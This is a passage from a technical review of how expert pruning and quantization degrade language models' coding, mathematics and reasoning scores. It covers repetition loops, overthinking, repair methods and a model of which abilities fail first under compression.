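After pruning, the router chooses from the experts that remain. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a token: all its original experts remain, substitutes replace some of them (the most common case), or substitutes replace them all. The last outcome becomes much more common with heavier pruning. If a router uses eight experts per token and a developer deletes half of each layer's experts at random, all eight will be missing for roughly 0.4 percent of tokens in each layer. If only a quarter of the experts remain, the figure is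 about 10 percent. REAP should do better than random deletion, but it faces the same problem.

Lasby and colleagues report that two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, lost no more than 2 percent on code generation after half their experts were deleted. Earlier studies had favoured merging experts over deleting them, but they relied on multiple-choice tests and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Deletion did better than merging on tasks where the model had to write out its answer.

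Smaller models lost more. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, applied REAP to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Their three coding tests run from short functions (HumanEval+) through contest problems (LiveCodeBench) to repairs in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). The last column of the table converts each loss to log-odds, where a uniform loss would give equal values:

| Model and test | Unpruned | Half the experts | Points lost | Share of solves lost | Loss in log-odds |
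|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ | 91.5% | 88.4% | 3.1 | 3% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.6, LiveCodeBench | 71.9% | 66.4% | 5.5 | 8% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6, SWE-bench Verified | 17.0% | 12.6% | 4.4 | 26% | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 67.1% | 12.8 | 16% | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.7, LiveCodeBench | 37.4% | 26.7% | 10.7 | 29% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 5.2% | 1.2% | 4.0 | 77% | 1.51 |

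After pruning, Qwen3.6 solved a quarter fewer tasks on the hardest test and almost as many as before on the easiest, but a uniform drop in log-odds across the tests explains this well. GLM-4.7 lost more on SWE-bench Verified than a uniform drop would predict, but that result rests on a fall from about 26 of 500 tasks solved to 6. The log-odds of a benchmark average are only a rough guide, since each benchmark mixes easy and hard items.

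Subject matter made a larger difference. The same pruned Qwen3.6 lost 4.6 points on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and 16.5 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, found a similar split after removing a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b. With REAP, the score on AIME 2025 went from 76.7 to 73.3 percent, within the margin of error, while the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fell from 64.5 to 47.7. When they instead ranked experts by how much of the router's weight each received, the mathematics score fell to 46.7 and the science score only to 56.9. Which subject loses more therefore depends partly on which experts are removed, and it need not be the harder subject.

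A few experts matter for almost every task. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its GSM8K score fell from 90 to 42 percent. Its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 80 to 76 percent. Deleting randomly chosen experts did no measurable harm. The three experts produce extremely large values that later layers depend on to distribute attention across the text. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, removing ten such experts reduced scores on competition mathematics to zero.

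### Endless repetition and its repairs

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) pruned more heavily with REAP, keeping only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer of Ornith-1.5-122B, a reasoning model. The pruned model solved 71 of 120 easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems, while the unpruned model, quantized to the same 2 bits, solved 107. On 44 problems, the pruned model's reasoning trace began repeating itself word for word and continued until it reached the token limit, which never happened with the unpruned model. The surviving experts were bit-for-bit identical in both models, so the loops came from pruning, not quantization.

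The easiest repair was a sampling penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have appeared recently. It raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86 and reduced the number of loops from 44 to 25. On another 124 problems, the number solved rose only from 74 to 80, which could be chance. A small edit to the weights, designed by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, looked promising on the problems used to develop it, but on new problems the edited model solved fewer than the unedited one.

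Jha got better results with a program that stops the model when the end of its text begins to repeat and starts a new attempt, up to three in all. Combined with the sampling penalty, this raised the number solved from 89 to 104 on 130 held-out problems. Jha then trained small corrections to the surviving experts to bring each layer's output closer to the original's, and restored two experts per layer. This version solved 116 under the same rules, a gain of 9.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.1 to 15.4), but took 1.7 times as long. Wrong answers fell from 16 to 8 and unfinished loops from 9 to 4. The final comparison included only pruned models, so it doesn't show how much of the original ability came back.

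The corrected model solved ten more of the 67 medium problems and two more of the 63 easy ones, but only three easy problems had been left to solve. In log-odds, the gain was about 0.8 on medium problems and 1.1 on easy ones, so the larger count on medium problems doesn't show that the correction helped more with harder problems. Jha left out the benchmark's hard problems because they would have taken too much computing.

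## Does quantization hurt hard problems more than easy ones?

### Where the rounding errors come from

The simplest quantization software spaces the available values evenly between the smallest and largest number in a group. With b bits per number, the step size is

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

If the weights in a group range from −0.8 to 0.7, a 4-bit code gives steps of 0.1, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05. The largest possible error is about 0.11 with 3 bits and 0.003 with 8. One unusually large weight stretches the range and makes the steps coarser for the whole group.

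A rounded weight has the same error for every token. Developers can also round the activations, which lets the processor multiply in low precision. Activation errors change with the text and can be larger, because activations often include a few extreme values. Developers can also round the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The model reads the cache each time it writes a token, so an error stored early in a reasoning trace can affect everything after it. Rounding keeps every cache entry, whereas some other methods delete old ones.

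The label W4A16 means 4 bits for weights and 16 for activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits each for weights, activations and the KV cache. Several methods try to limit the damage from rounding. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the errors. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply the largest activations so that rounding harms them less. FlatQuant evens out extreme values before rounding.

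### Competition problems and school problems

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The tests included GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems selected from MATH) and AIME-120 (120 competition problems from 2022 to 2025).

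With weights, activations and cache all quantized to 8 bits, each model lost less than 1 point on average under the best method. Liu and colleagues also call 4-bit weights nearly lossless, but the loss on hard problems can be much larger than the average. The 70-billion-parameter Llama with 4-bit AWQ weights lost 2.6 points on average, but it fell from 59.2 to 52.5 percent on AIME-120 and only from 94.1 to 93.9 percent on the easier GSM8K. Models with 3-bit weights usually lost much more. The loss also depended on the sample text used to tune the method. At 3 bits with GPTQ, the smallest model averaged 38.1 percent when the sample came from mathematical reasoning and 28.3 percent when it came from Wikipedia.

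Liu and colleagues report that quantization lowered scores more on harder tests, with a drop up to four times as large on AIME-120 as on GSM8K. Most of that difference would appear even if quantization weakened the model equally on both tests, because a small drop in log-odds lowers a pass rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). In their results, the unquantized 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 45.0 percent on AIME-120 and 91.4 percent on GSM8K. The products are 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.248 and 0.914 × 0.086 = 0.079, so the same drop in log-odds should lower the AIME-120 score by about three times as many points, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 to explain. Liu and colleagues did not make this calculation, which is approximate because it treats all items in a test as equally hard.

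However, the ratio of four summarizes the results poorly. With 3-bit AWQ, this Qwen model lost 15.0 points on AIME-120 and 2.4 on GSM8K, a ratio of about six, while the smallest Qwen lost 18 to 19 points on each. The table converts the published 3-bit AWQ scores of six models to log-odds. On that scale, a uniform loss would give similar values for both tests.

| Model | AIME-120 | GSM8K | Log-odds lost, AIME-120 | Log-odds lost, GSM8K |
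|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 21.7% → 3.3% | 84.6% → 65.8% | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.0% → 30.0% | 91.4% → 89.0% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | 34.2% → 15.0% | 88.8% → 84.8% | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 55.8% → 47.5% | 93.9% → 92.6% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 58.3% | 96.3% → 95.9% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Llama 70B | 59.2% → 42.5% | 94.1% → 93.5% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Scores fell more on AIME-120 in every row, so a uniform loss doesn't fully explain the results. Any single row is weak evidence, because one AIME-120 problem is worth 0.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 5 points on AIME-120 with 4-bit GPTQ weights.

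With GPTQ at 3 bits, log-odds fell more on AIME-120 than on GSM8K in only four of the six models. QwQ-32B lost less than a point on either test. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 40.5 points on GSM8K and 19.2 on AIME-120, but this apparently strong counterexample may have come from one badly quantized copy. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with 3-bit GPTQ, and its GSM8K score fell by only 3.6 points.

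### Longer problems can lose more at equal pass rates

MATH-500 and GSM8K allow a cleaner comparison because the smallest Qwen started with almost the same score on both, 84.4 and 84.6 percent. After 3-bit AWQ, it scored 48.8 on MATH-500 and 65.8 on GSM8K. Lotfi and colleagues found nearly the same result, with scores of 47.0 and 63.5. Because the starting scores are so close, the drop on MATH-500 is larger on any scale.

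A larger model shows the same pattern under harsher quantization. Liu and colleagues used MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share one scale factor, for the weights, activations and cache of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model's score fell from 94.1 to 89.5 percent on GSM8K, but from 96.0 to 66.4 percent on MATH-500. FlatQuant, also with 4 bits throughout, kept the MATH-500 score at 95.4 percent.

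These models' baseline pass rates were no lower on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, so something other than difficulty must have made them lose more points on MATH-500 after quantization. Longer answers may be one reason. Before quantization, the smallest Qwen wrote about 5,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem and 2,700 per GSM8K problem, so errors had more chances to accumulate on MATH-500. But the problems also differ in content, with more algebra in MATH-500. And not every model lost more on MATH-500. With 3-bit AWQ, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 on GSM8K.

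Models that write short solutions show a similar difference. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit AWQ weights, the largest Llama fell from 80.0 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K and from 50.7 to 46.4 on MATH. A uniform loss that matched the GSM8K result would have lowered the MATH score by about 0.7 points, not 4.3. Measured in log-odds, accuracy fell more on MATH than on GSM8K in all seven models with AWQ and in five with GPTQ.

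Li and colleagues also report that quantization often reduced AIME scores to zero, but the unquantized models had solved at most 10 of its 90 problems. They write that the damage grows with MATH's difficulty levels. However, their figures give each level's share of all errors, and the share from level 5, the hardest, did not consistently rise. With AWQ, it fell from 35.7 to 31.5 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose from 39.1 to 40.1 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. A model that already fails most level 5 problems can make few additional errors there.

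### Hard tests that lost little

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* found that quantization did not always lower scores the most on hard tests. It classes GSM8K, MMLU and the hardest level of MATH as difficult, and ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and Winogrande as less demanding. MMLU scores barely changed with 4-bit AWQ in most of the 12 models, while some scores on the three less demanding tests fell by more than 3 points.

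Quantization took few points off some hard tests because the models' scores on them were already low. After 4-bit GPTQ, a 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 33.4 to 8.0 percent on GSM8K and from 4.2 to 0.3 percent on the hardest MATH problems. The drop in points was more than six times as large on GSM8K, but the model lost 93 percent of its correct answers on the MATH problems, compared with 76 percent on GSM8K. The drop in log-odds was also larger on the MATH problems, at 2.7 compared with 1.7.

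Floor effects don't explain every exception. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.7 points on GSM8K, falling from 90.8 to 88.2. A uniform loss of that size would have lowered its score of 31.0 on the hardest MATH problems by 5.7 points, but the score fell by only 1.5.

Results for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show that the quantization method can matter more than problem difficulty. With 4-bit AWQ weights, the model's score was unchanged on GSM8K and rose by a point on the hardest MATH problems. But its score fell from 76.2 to 47.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions. A 4-bit GPTQ version scored 72.9 on IFEval, so 4-bit weights alone did not cause the drop.

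These models did not write the long reasoning traces that Liu and colleagues studied, and many of the tests were multiple choice. A quantized model could therefore lose little accuracy on MMLU and still lose a lot on AIME-120. The results also show that a benchmark's reputation for difficulty is a poor predictor of whether quantization will lower scores on it.

### What goes wrong in the reasoning

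Li and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each failed solution. DeepSeek-R1 and four other language models classified it, and human annotators decided cases where the models did not agree enough. The categories included conceptual errors (misunderstanding the problem), method errors (using the wrong procedure or formula), execution errors (arithmetic or algebra mistakes), and gaps in logic. The automatic labels matched the final human judgments in 97.2 percent of 9,908 cases.

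One problem was to find the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. The quantized model completed the squares correctly and reached (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² − 34 + c = 0. It then set −34 + c, rather than 34 − c, equal to 1 and answered 35 instead of 33.

Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly harms procedure and execution. Execution errors made up 14 percent of the largest Llama's failures before quantization and 26 percent of its AWQ version's failures on problems the original had solved. The share of method errors rose from 11 to 17 percent. Conceptual errors still made up more than half of these new failures. The new failures are also all on problems the original model could solve, where slips may account for a larger share of failures even without quantization. A fairer comparison would run the original model again and classify its errors on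 problems it had solved before.

Lotfi and colleagues found another kind of failure in reasoning models, "overthinking," in which the model reaches the right answer in its trace but doesn't give it as the final answer. They used GPT-5 to classify errors on MATH-500, after checking its labels against human ones. The smallest Qwen made 72 errors before quantization, of which 19 (26 percent) were overthinking. After 3-bit AWQ, it made 265 errors, of which 139 (52 percent) were overthinking.

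Lotfi and colleagues give that percentage as an upper limit, and it comes from the smallest model and the most damaging of three methods. With 3-bit GPTQ, overthinking caused 39 of 142 errors, or 27 percent, almost the same share as before quantization. With AWQ, errors other than overthinking rose from 53 to 126, so overthinking was only part of the damage. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless write in a summary of the study that arithmetic and logical errors stayed roughly flat and that the model had not lost its mathematical ability.

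Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantized models the same partial text and compared their next-token probabilities. The probabilities differed most where the original model was uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" are more likely at those points, so a small rounding error can make the model start a new line of reasoning. The probabilities of symbols and digits changed much less.

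Lotfi and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the probability of 50 words that express hesitation. In the smallest Qwen with 3-bit AWQ, overthinking errors on MATH-500 fell from 139 to 58 and accuracy rose from 47.0 to 61.2 percent, still far below the unquantized model's 85.6. Penalising random words had almost no effect. The result supports the explanation, but they report results at the best penalty strength for each setting, which makes the gains look larger. The penalty also helped the unquantized models, so it corrects a general weakness as well as damage from quantization.

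### Do quantized models write more?

Liu and colleagues found that quantization did not clearly lengthen reasoning traces in settings that preserved accuracy, but did with 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout, especially in small models. Lotfi and colleagues' results agree. Their smallest Qwen went from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens per MATH-500 problem after 3-bit AWQ, while the 14-billion-parameter model's average over five tests rose only from 8,500 to 9,700.

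More sensitive measurements also find longer reasoning traces with milder quantization. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared thinking length on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems, with three attempts at each. Quantization that changed the model's output made Qwen3-8B's traces 2 to 3 percent longer. This increase was statistically significant with so many problems, but it was small relative to the 19 percent variation between runs and could easily be missed on a chart of average lengths. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantized models with 4 to 30 billion parameters can keep their accuracy while writing longer and more repetitive traces, which offsets some of the time saved on each token.

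In an extreme case, quantization can keep a model from finishing its answers within the token limit. Some newer models replace much of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update at every token. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that plain 4-bit rounding of this state made a Kimi model write an average of 63,400 tokens on AIME, close to its limit of 65,536, and get almost no answers right. Longer traces are riskier on hard problems, which already use more of the token limit. Most of the disagreement between studies comes from how heavily they quantized the model and how small a change they could detect.

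### Repairing a quantized model

Some of the damage is reversible. Li and colleagues cut off each failed solution at its first mistake and had a larger model complete it correctly. They then trained the quantized model to prefer the correct continuation to its own. Training on 332 examples took 3 to 5 minutes on one graphics processor. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama with 4-bit AWQ weights improved from 29.6 to 36.8 percent, above the 32.4 percent that Li and colleagues list for the full-precision model.

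That comparison makes the repair look better than it is. The full-precision model had first been trained to write solutions in a fixed format, which seems to have weakened some models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 87.0 percent on GSM8K before this training and 75.5 percent after it. Less than half of the improvement came from choosing the examples carefully. Across two 3-billion-parameter models and two quantization methods, the average score on three tests rose by about 4.1 points with the targeted examples and 2.4 with the same number of random mathematics examples.

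Longer training can let the weights adapt to rounding. Quantization-aware training trains the model on ordinary examples while rounding its weights and activations. Quantization-aware distillation instead trains the rounded model to match the full-precision model's outputs, as NVIDIA did to repair Lightning. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on NVIDIA's 4-bit format, using 0.3 to 6 billion tokens of training text.

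For the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super, quantization without further training lowered the AIME 2025 score from 46.0 to 32.3 percent and the MATH-500 score from 95.8 to 91.4. The AIME score fell by three times as many points, but by slightly less in log-odds (0.58 against 0.76), so the damage wasn't concentrated on the harder test. Distillation brought the scores back to 45.6 and 94.6, while ordinary quantization-aware training reached only 41.5 on AIME.

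Quantization-aware training did worse with models that had learned through reinforcement learning. AceReason, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 63.5 percent on AIME 2025 before quantization and 58.7 after. Quantization-aware training lowered the score to 46.1, while distillation raised it to 62.0. Quantization-aware training may have taught the model to imitate its new examples at the expense of skills it had learned earlier. In a separate test on Llama Nemotron Super, the model trained this way had exactly the same average prediction error on held-out text as the original, but its token probabilities differed substantially. Distillation kept the probabilities much closer to the original's. The benchmark results for distillation may be somewhat optimistic because Xin and colleagues chose among ten saved versions of each model by their average benchmark scores.

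### The newest 4-bit formats

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format has less rounding error than MXFP4 because its groups of values are half the size and each group's scale can be set more finely. Xin and colleagues report that very large models usually keep their accuracy in NVFP4 without further training, while smaller models and sensitive tasks often lose some. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning are also vulnerable, but the evidence for this is mixed. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120, and the distilled Qwen of the same size lost about 10. With 3-bit GPTQ, QwQ lost 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2.

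Xin and colleagues tested a newer model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Quantizing it to NVFP4 lowered its AIME 2025 score from 89.1 to 85.0 percent and its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 33.0 to 30.5 percent. In log-odds, those drops are 0.37 and 0.12. AIME was the easiest of the five tests for this model, but its score fell the most. Distillation then raised the AIME score to 87.9 percent and the SciCode score to 32.3 percent.

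## Which abilities fail first, and can that be predicted?

### One order of failure under seven kinds of damage

A benchmark's difficulty does not reliably predict what compression will damage, as *Exploring the Trade-Offs* found for quantization. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, looked for a better predictor. They started from semantic dementia, a brain disease in which patients lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and the ability to name things before the ability to recognise them. Small artificial networks had shown similar patterns when researchers damaged them.

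Wang and Bagci damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ, which all use sample text to limit the damage. The 16 tasks included addition, capital cities, science questions and looking up a code given in the prompt. Each model answered every task in four formats: choosing from options, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON (a structured data format), and writing it twice, separated by a comma. They preregistered the main tests, recording their predictions and the pass marks before running the analysis.

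They corrected every score for guessing. A model that falls from 85 to 55 percent on a four-option test, where guessing earns 25, has kept (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or half, of its ability. They then modeled the share of ability kept, c, as

c = e^(−n × h).

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of one task in one format, which stays the same as the damage grows. If some damage leaves 80 percent of an ability with a fragility of 1, it leaves 0.8³, or 51 percent, of an ability with a fragility of 3. This is a rank-one model, because the logarithm of c is the product of one number for the task and one for the damage. Fitted separately to each model and kind of damage, it explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the losses.

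Abilities failed in a similar order under different kinds of damage. Within a model, task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. Fragilities under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with those under random damage, even though compression methods choose what to remove or how to round and so could have produced a different order. The result didn't depend only on a few extreme tasks, since the correlation was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. Shuffling the task labels rarely gave a correlation above 0.18.

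An earlier study of quantization also suggests that the original model largely determines which inputs a quantized model handles worse. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse quantized models predicted each of 10,000 web documents. Across 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so different methods mostly failed on the same documents. The 3-bit errors also tended to be smaller on documents that produced larger activations in the original model's last layer, with average correlations of −0.66 to −0.80 in four models.

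### Answer margin predicts the order better than accuracy

The answer margin is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer and gets two items right. On item A the margin is 2, so the right answer is about 7 times as probable as the best wrong one. On item B the margin is 4, so it is about 55 times as probable. Now suppose compression changes each margin by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model still gets item A right 84 percent of the time and item B 98 percent. If the standard deviation is 4, the figures are 69 and 84 percent. Accuracy before compression was the same on both items, so it could not have predicted this difference.

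Wang and Bagci show that if survival depends only on the ratio of the margin to the noise, the rank-one formula can hold only if fragility is proportional to a negative power of the margin. The median power in their data was about −2, but it ranged from −0.7 to −3.1 across models. With a power of −2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. When a model retains 90 percent of its ability on one task, it retains 66 percent on a task with half the margin. Wang and Bagci worked out this explanation after seeing the data, so although it fits, it was not tested as a prediction.

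Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63 percent of the variation in task fragility. Baseline accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. The models also largely agreed on which tasks were fragile, with a median correlation of 0.946 between their task fragilities. Wang and Bagci found that removing the part explained by margin lowered this correlation to 0.678, while removing the part explained by accuracy lowered it only to 0.921. Difficulty, which evaluators usually measure by accuracy, is therefore a proxy for margin.

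Wang and Bagci measured accuracy from single attempts, always taking the most probable output. Repeated random sampling would reveal some of the difference in margin. If the two answers in the example were the only possible ones, the pass rate would be 88 percent on item A and 98 percent on item B. But sampling can't distinguish large margins. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smallest average margin on any task was about 11. At that margin, a wrong answer would turn up about once in 60,000 attempts.

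The margin is also better at predicting which tasks will fail than which items will. For single items, its rank correlation with survival was 0.55 to 0.66 when the model chose from options, but only 0.04 to 0.27 when it wrote the answer. Whether a fact had survived random damage was a much better guide to whether compression would remove it, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 for the three compression methods.

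Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already linked margins to changed answers in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They measured the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options, whether or not either was right. On MMLU, the gap in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones changed. This helps explain why many answers can change while the average score barely does. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones but change less often, and on questions with four options, a wrong answer that changes has about a one in three chance of becoming right.

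The assumption that compression acts like random noise also has independent support. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Nine unrelated kinds of damage reduced small margins about as often as they increased them. For a given amount of damage, the number of next-token choices that changed depended largely on how many of all the choices had margins near zero. Felicio studied single tokens, so the result doesn't show how many finished answers became wrong.

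### Rare answers and strict formats

Within a task, more common answers also tend to survive more damage. Wang and Bagci measured frequency in Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. Among capitals that a model originally knew, those that appeared more often alongside their country tended to survive more damage, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. For science questions, the correlation with the answer's frequency was 0.38. For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, it was 0.08, as expected if frequency matters mainly for recall.

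This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that compression spared rare facts. Chang and colleagues also found that 3-bit quantization usually reduced accuracy least on obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci argue that these results concern the popularity of the question's subject, not of its answer. In their own data, recall lasted longer for capitals with common names even when the countries were equally common, but common countries had no consistent advantage when the capitals were equally common.

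Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues included facts the original model didn't know. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also counted losses among answers the original model had got right. In one comparison, removing 5 percent of the layers made the model lose 19 percent of these answers on obscure subjects and 38 to 40 percent on the others. The difference between subject and answer is a more promising explanation, but Wang and Bagci did not test it on Wu and colleagues' data.

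The answer format had an even larger effect. Under compression, writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from options, writing it in JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. If compression left 95 percent of the ability to choose, it would leave about 93 percent of the ability to write the bare answer and 72 percent of the ability to write it twice. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that pruned models can pick answers they no longer write.

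Much of the extra loss came from responses that broke the required format. When the task was to write an answer twice, 83 percent of the failures at intermediate damage were of this kind, and 79 percent of those still contained the right answer. Wang and Bagci could not explain why writing an answer twice was more fragile than writing JSON, which has more symbols to get right.

They then reexamined 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format. In Shrestha and colleagues' study of layer pruning, the gap between multiple-choice and written tasks shrank by roughly half. Liu and colleagues' finding that quantization reduced performance more on harder mathematics held up, because all of their mathematics tests used the same format.

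### How far the forecast can be trusted

Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility with random damage, then used it to predict the accuracy left after compression. They ran four calibration tasks on the compressed model to estimate the strength of the damage, h, and used the formula to predict scores on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability lost the same share. Using fragilities measured on other model families worked almost as well, with an error of 12 to 13 points. Predictions from baseline accuracy were hardly better than the equal-share assumption.

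An error of 11 points is far too large to support a claim that compression does no harm, since such claims usually concern losses of a point or two. Wang and Bagci had set a limit of 10 points for the error and exceeded it, although two runs of the same random damage differed by nearly 12. Under mild compression, when models kept at least 85 percent of their ability, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.65. An evaluator can therefore use a fragility profile to help decide what to test first, but still has to run the tests.

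The order also did not transfer between models under GPTQ. Within a model, abilities failed under GPTQ in an order reasonably close to the random-damage order, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90. Between models, the median correlation was 0.095, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. The GPTQ figure comes from six pairs of models, with three or four settings for each model, so noise may explain part of the failure to transfer. Borrowed random-damage profiles still predicted accuracy under GPTQ about as well as under pruning.

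The order did not hold for long answers, which is a more serious limit for hard problems. Wang and Bagci tested GSM8K with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling (writing a command for other software) in four models. They predicted that at least 75 percent of the 16 combinations of task and model would keep roughly the same place in the order under random noise and Wanda pruning, but only 10 (62.5 percent) did. GSM8K was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models. The outcome of a long solution depends on many choices, each with its own margin, and on whether the model notices and corrects mistakes, neither of which is captured by a single margin for the final answer.

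### When the rest of the network compensates

Damage inside a network doesn't always affect its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, the units that make up such a layer, across several model families and sizes. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the damage.

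Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how this repair changes with model size. Their prompts named two people, such as Mary and John, and then had John give something to someone, so the right next word was "Mary". Certain heads retrieve the right name and raise its score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it again. Gupta and colleagues disabled retrieval heads and divided the effect into parts:

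H = D − R − B − N.

D is the damage, the direct support that the disabled heads no longer give the right name. R is the gain from weaker suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and layers, and N is a small effect of the network's final rescaling step. H is the harm that reaches the output, measured as the fall in answer margin, the right name's lead over the wrong one. All five are in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

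Because disabling the same number of heads removes different amounts of support in different models, Gupta and colleagues compared the models at equal damage. These are the results for the smallest and largest Pythia models, which had the same training data:

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage (D) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair (R + B + N) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Harm at the output (H) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

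The small model more than made up for the damage, while the large one passed about three quarters of it on to the output. One reason is that suppression was initially much stronger in the small model, at 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, so there was more to release. Other attention heads also compensated less in the large model. In a second experiment, with damage of about 0.8 logits, they offset 80 percent of the damage left after the change in suppression in the 410M model, but only 9 percent in the 12B model. The contrast was similar when the retrieval heads were quantized to 4 bits: 55 percent of the damage reached the output at 410M and 91 percent at 12B. In OPT, another model family, that share rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion.

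Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression that is nearly harmless in a small model can be harmful in a large one, but their results don't show that large models usually lose more. The average margin was about 4.3 logits in both Pythia models, so a loss of 0.38 logits would seldom change the answer. The same compression may also do less initial damage in a larger model, and Dutta and colleagues found that larger models typically changed fewer answers after quantization. When Gupta and colleagues pruned heads at random, repair didn't consistently increase or decrease with model size. They studied one simple retrieval task, simulated the compression, and left the copy-suppression heads intact.

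### Testing an edit on a small model

Developers often try an edit on a small model first because it takes less compute, but Gupta and colleagues' results show that this can mislead them. Disabling the retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model would have seemed harmless, or even slightly helpful, although it removed support for the right answer. A developer who then made an equally damaging edit to the 12-billion-parameter model would lose most of that support at the output. The final test therefore has to use the model the developer will ship, and it should measure answer margins as well as accuracy, because a margin can shrink long before an answer changes.

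Wang and Bagci found that, under random damage, the order in which abilities failed in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen had a correlation of 0.90 with the order in smaller Qwen models. For short answers, a small model can therefore suggest which tasks are most at risk in a large one, but the strength of the damage has to be measured on the large model. For GPTQ and for long reasoning, the order needs a new test too.

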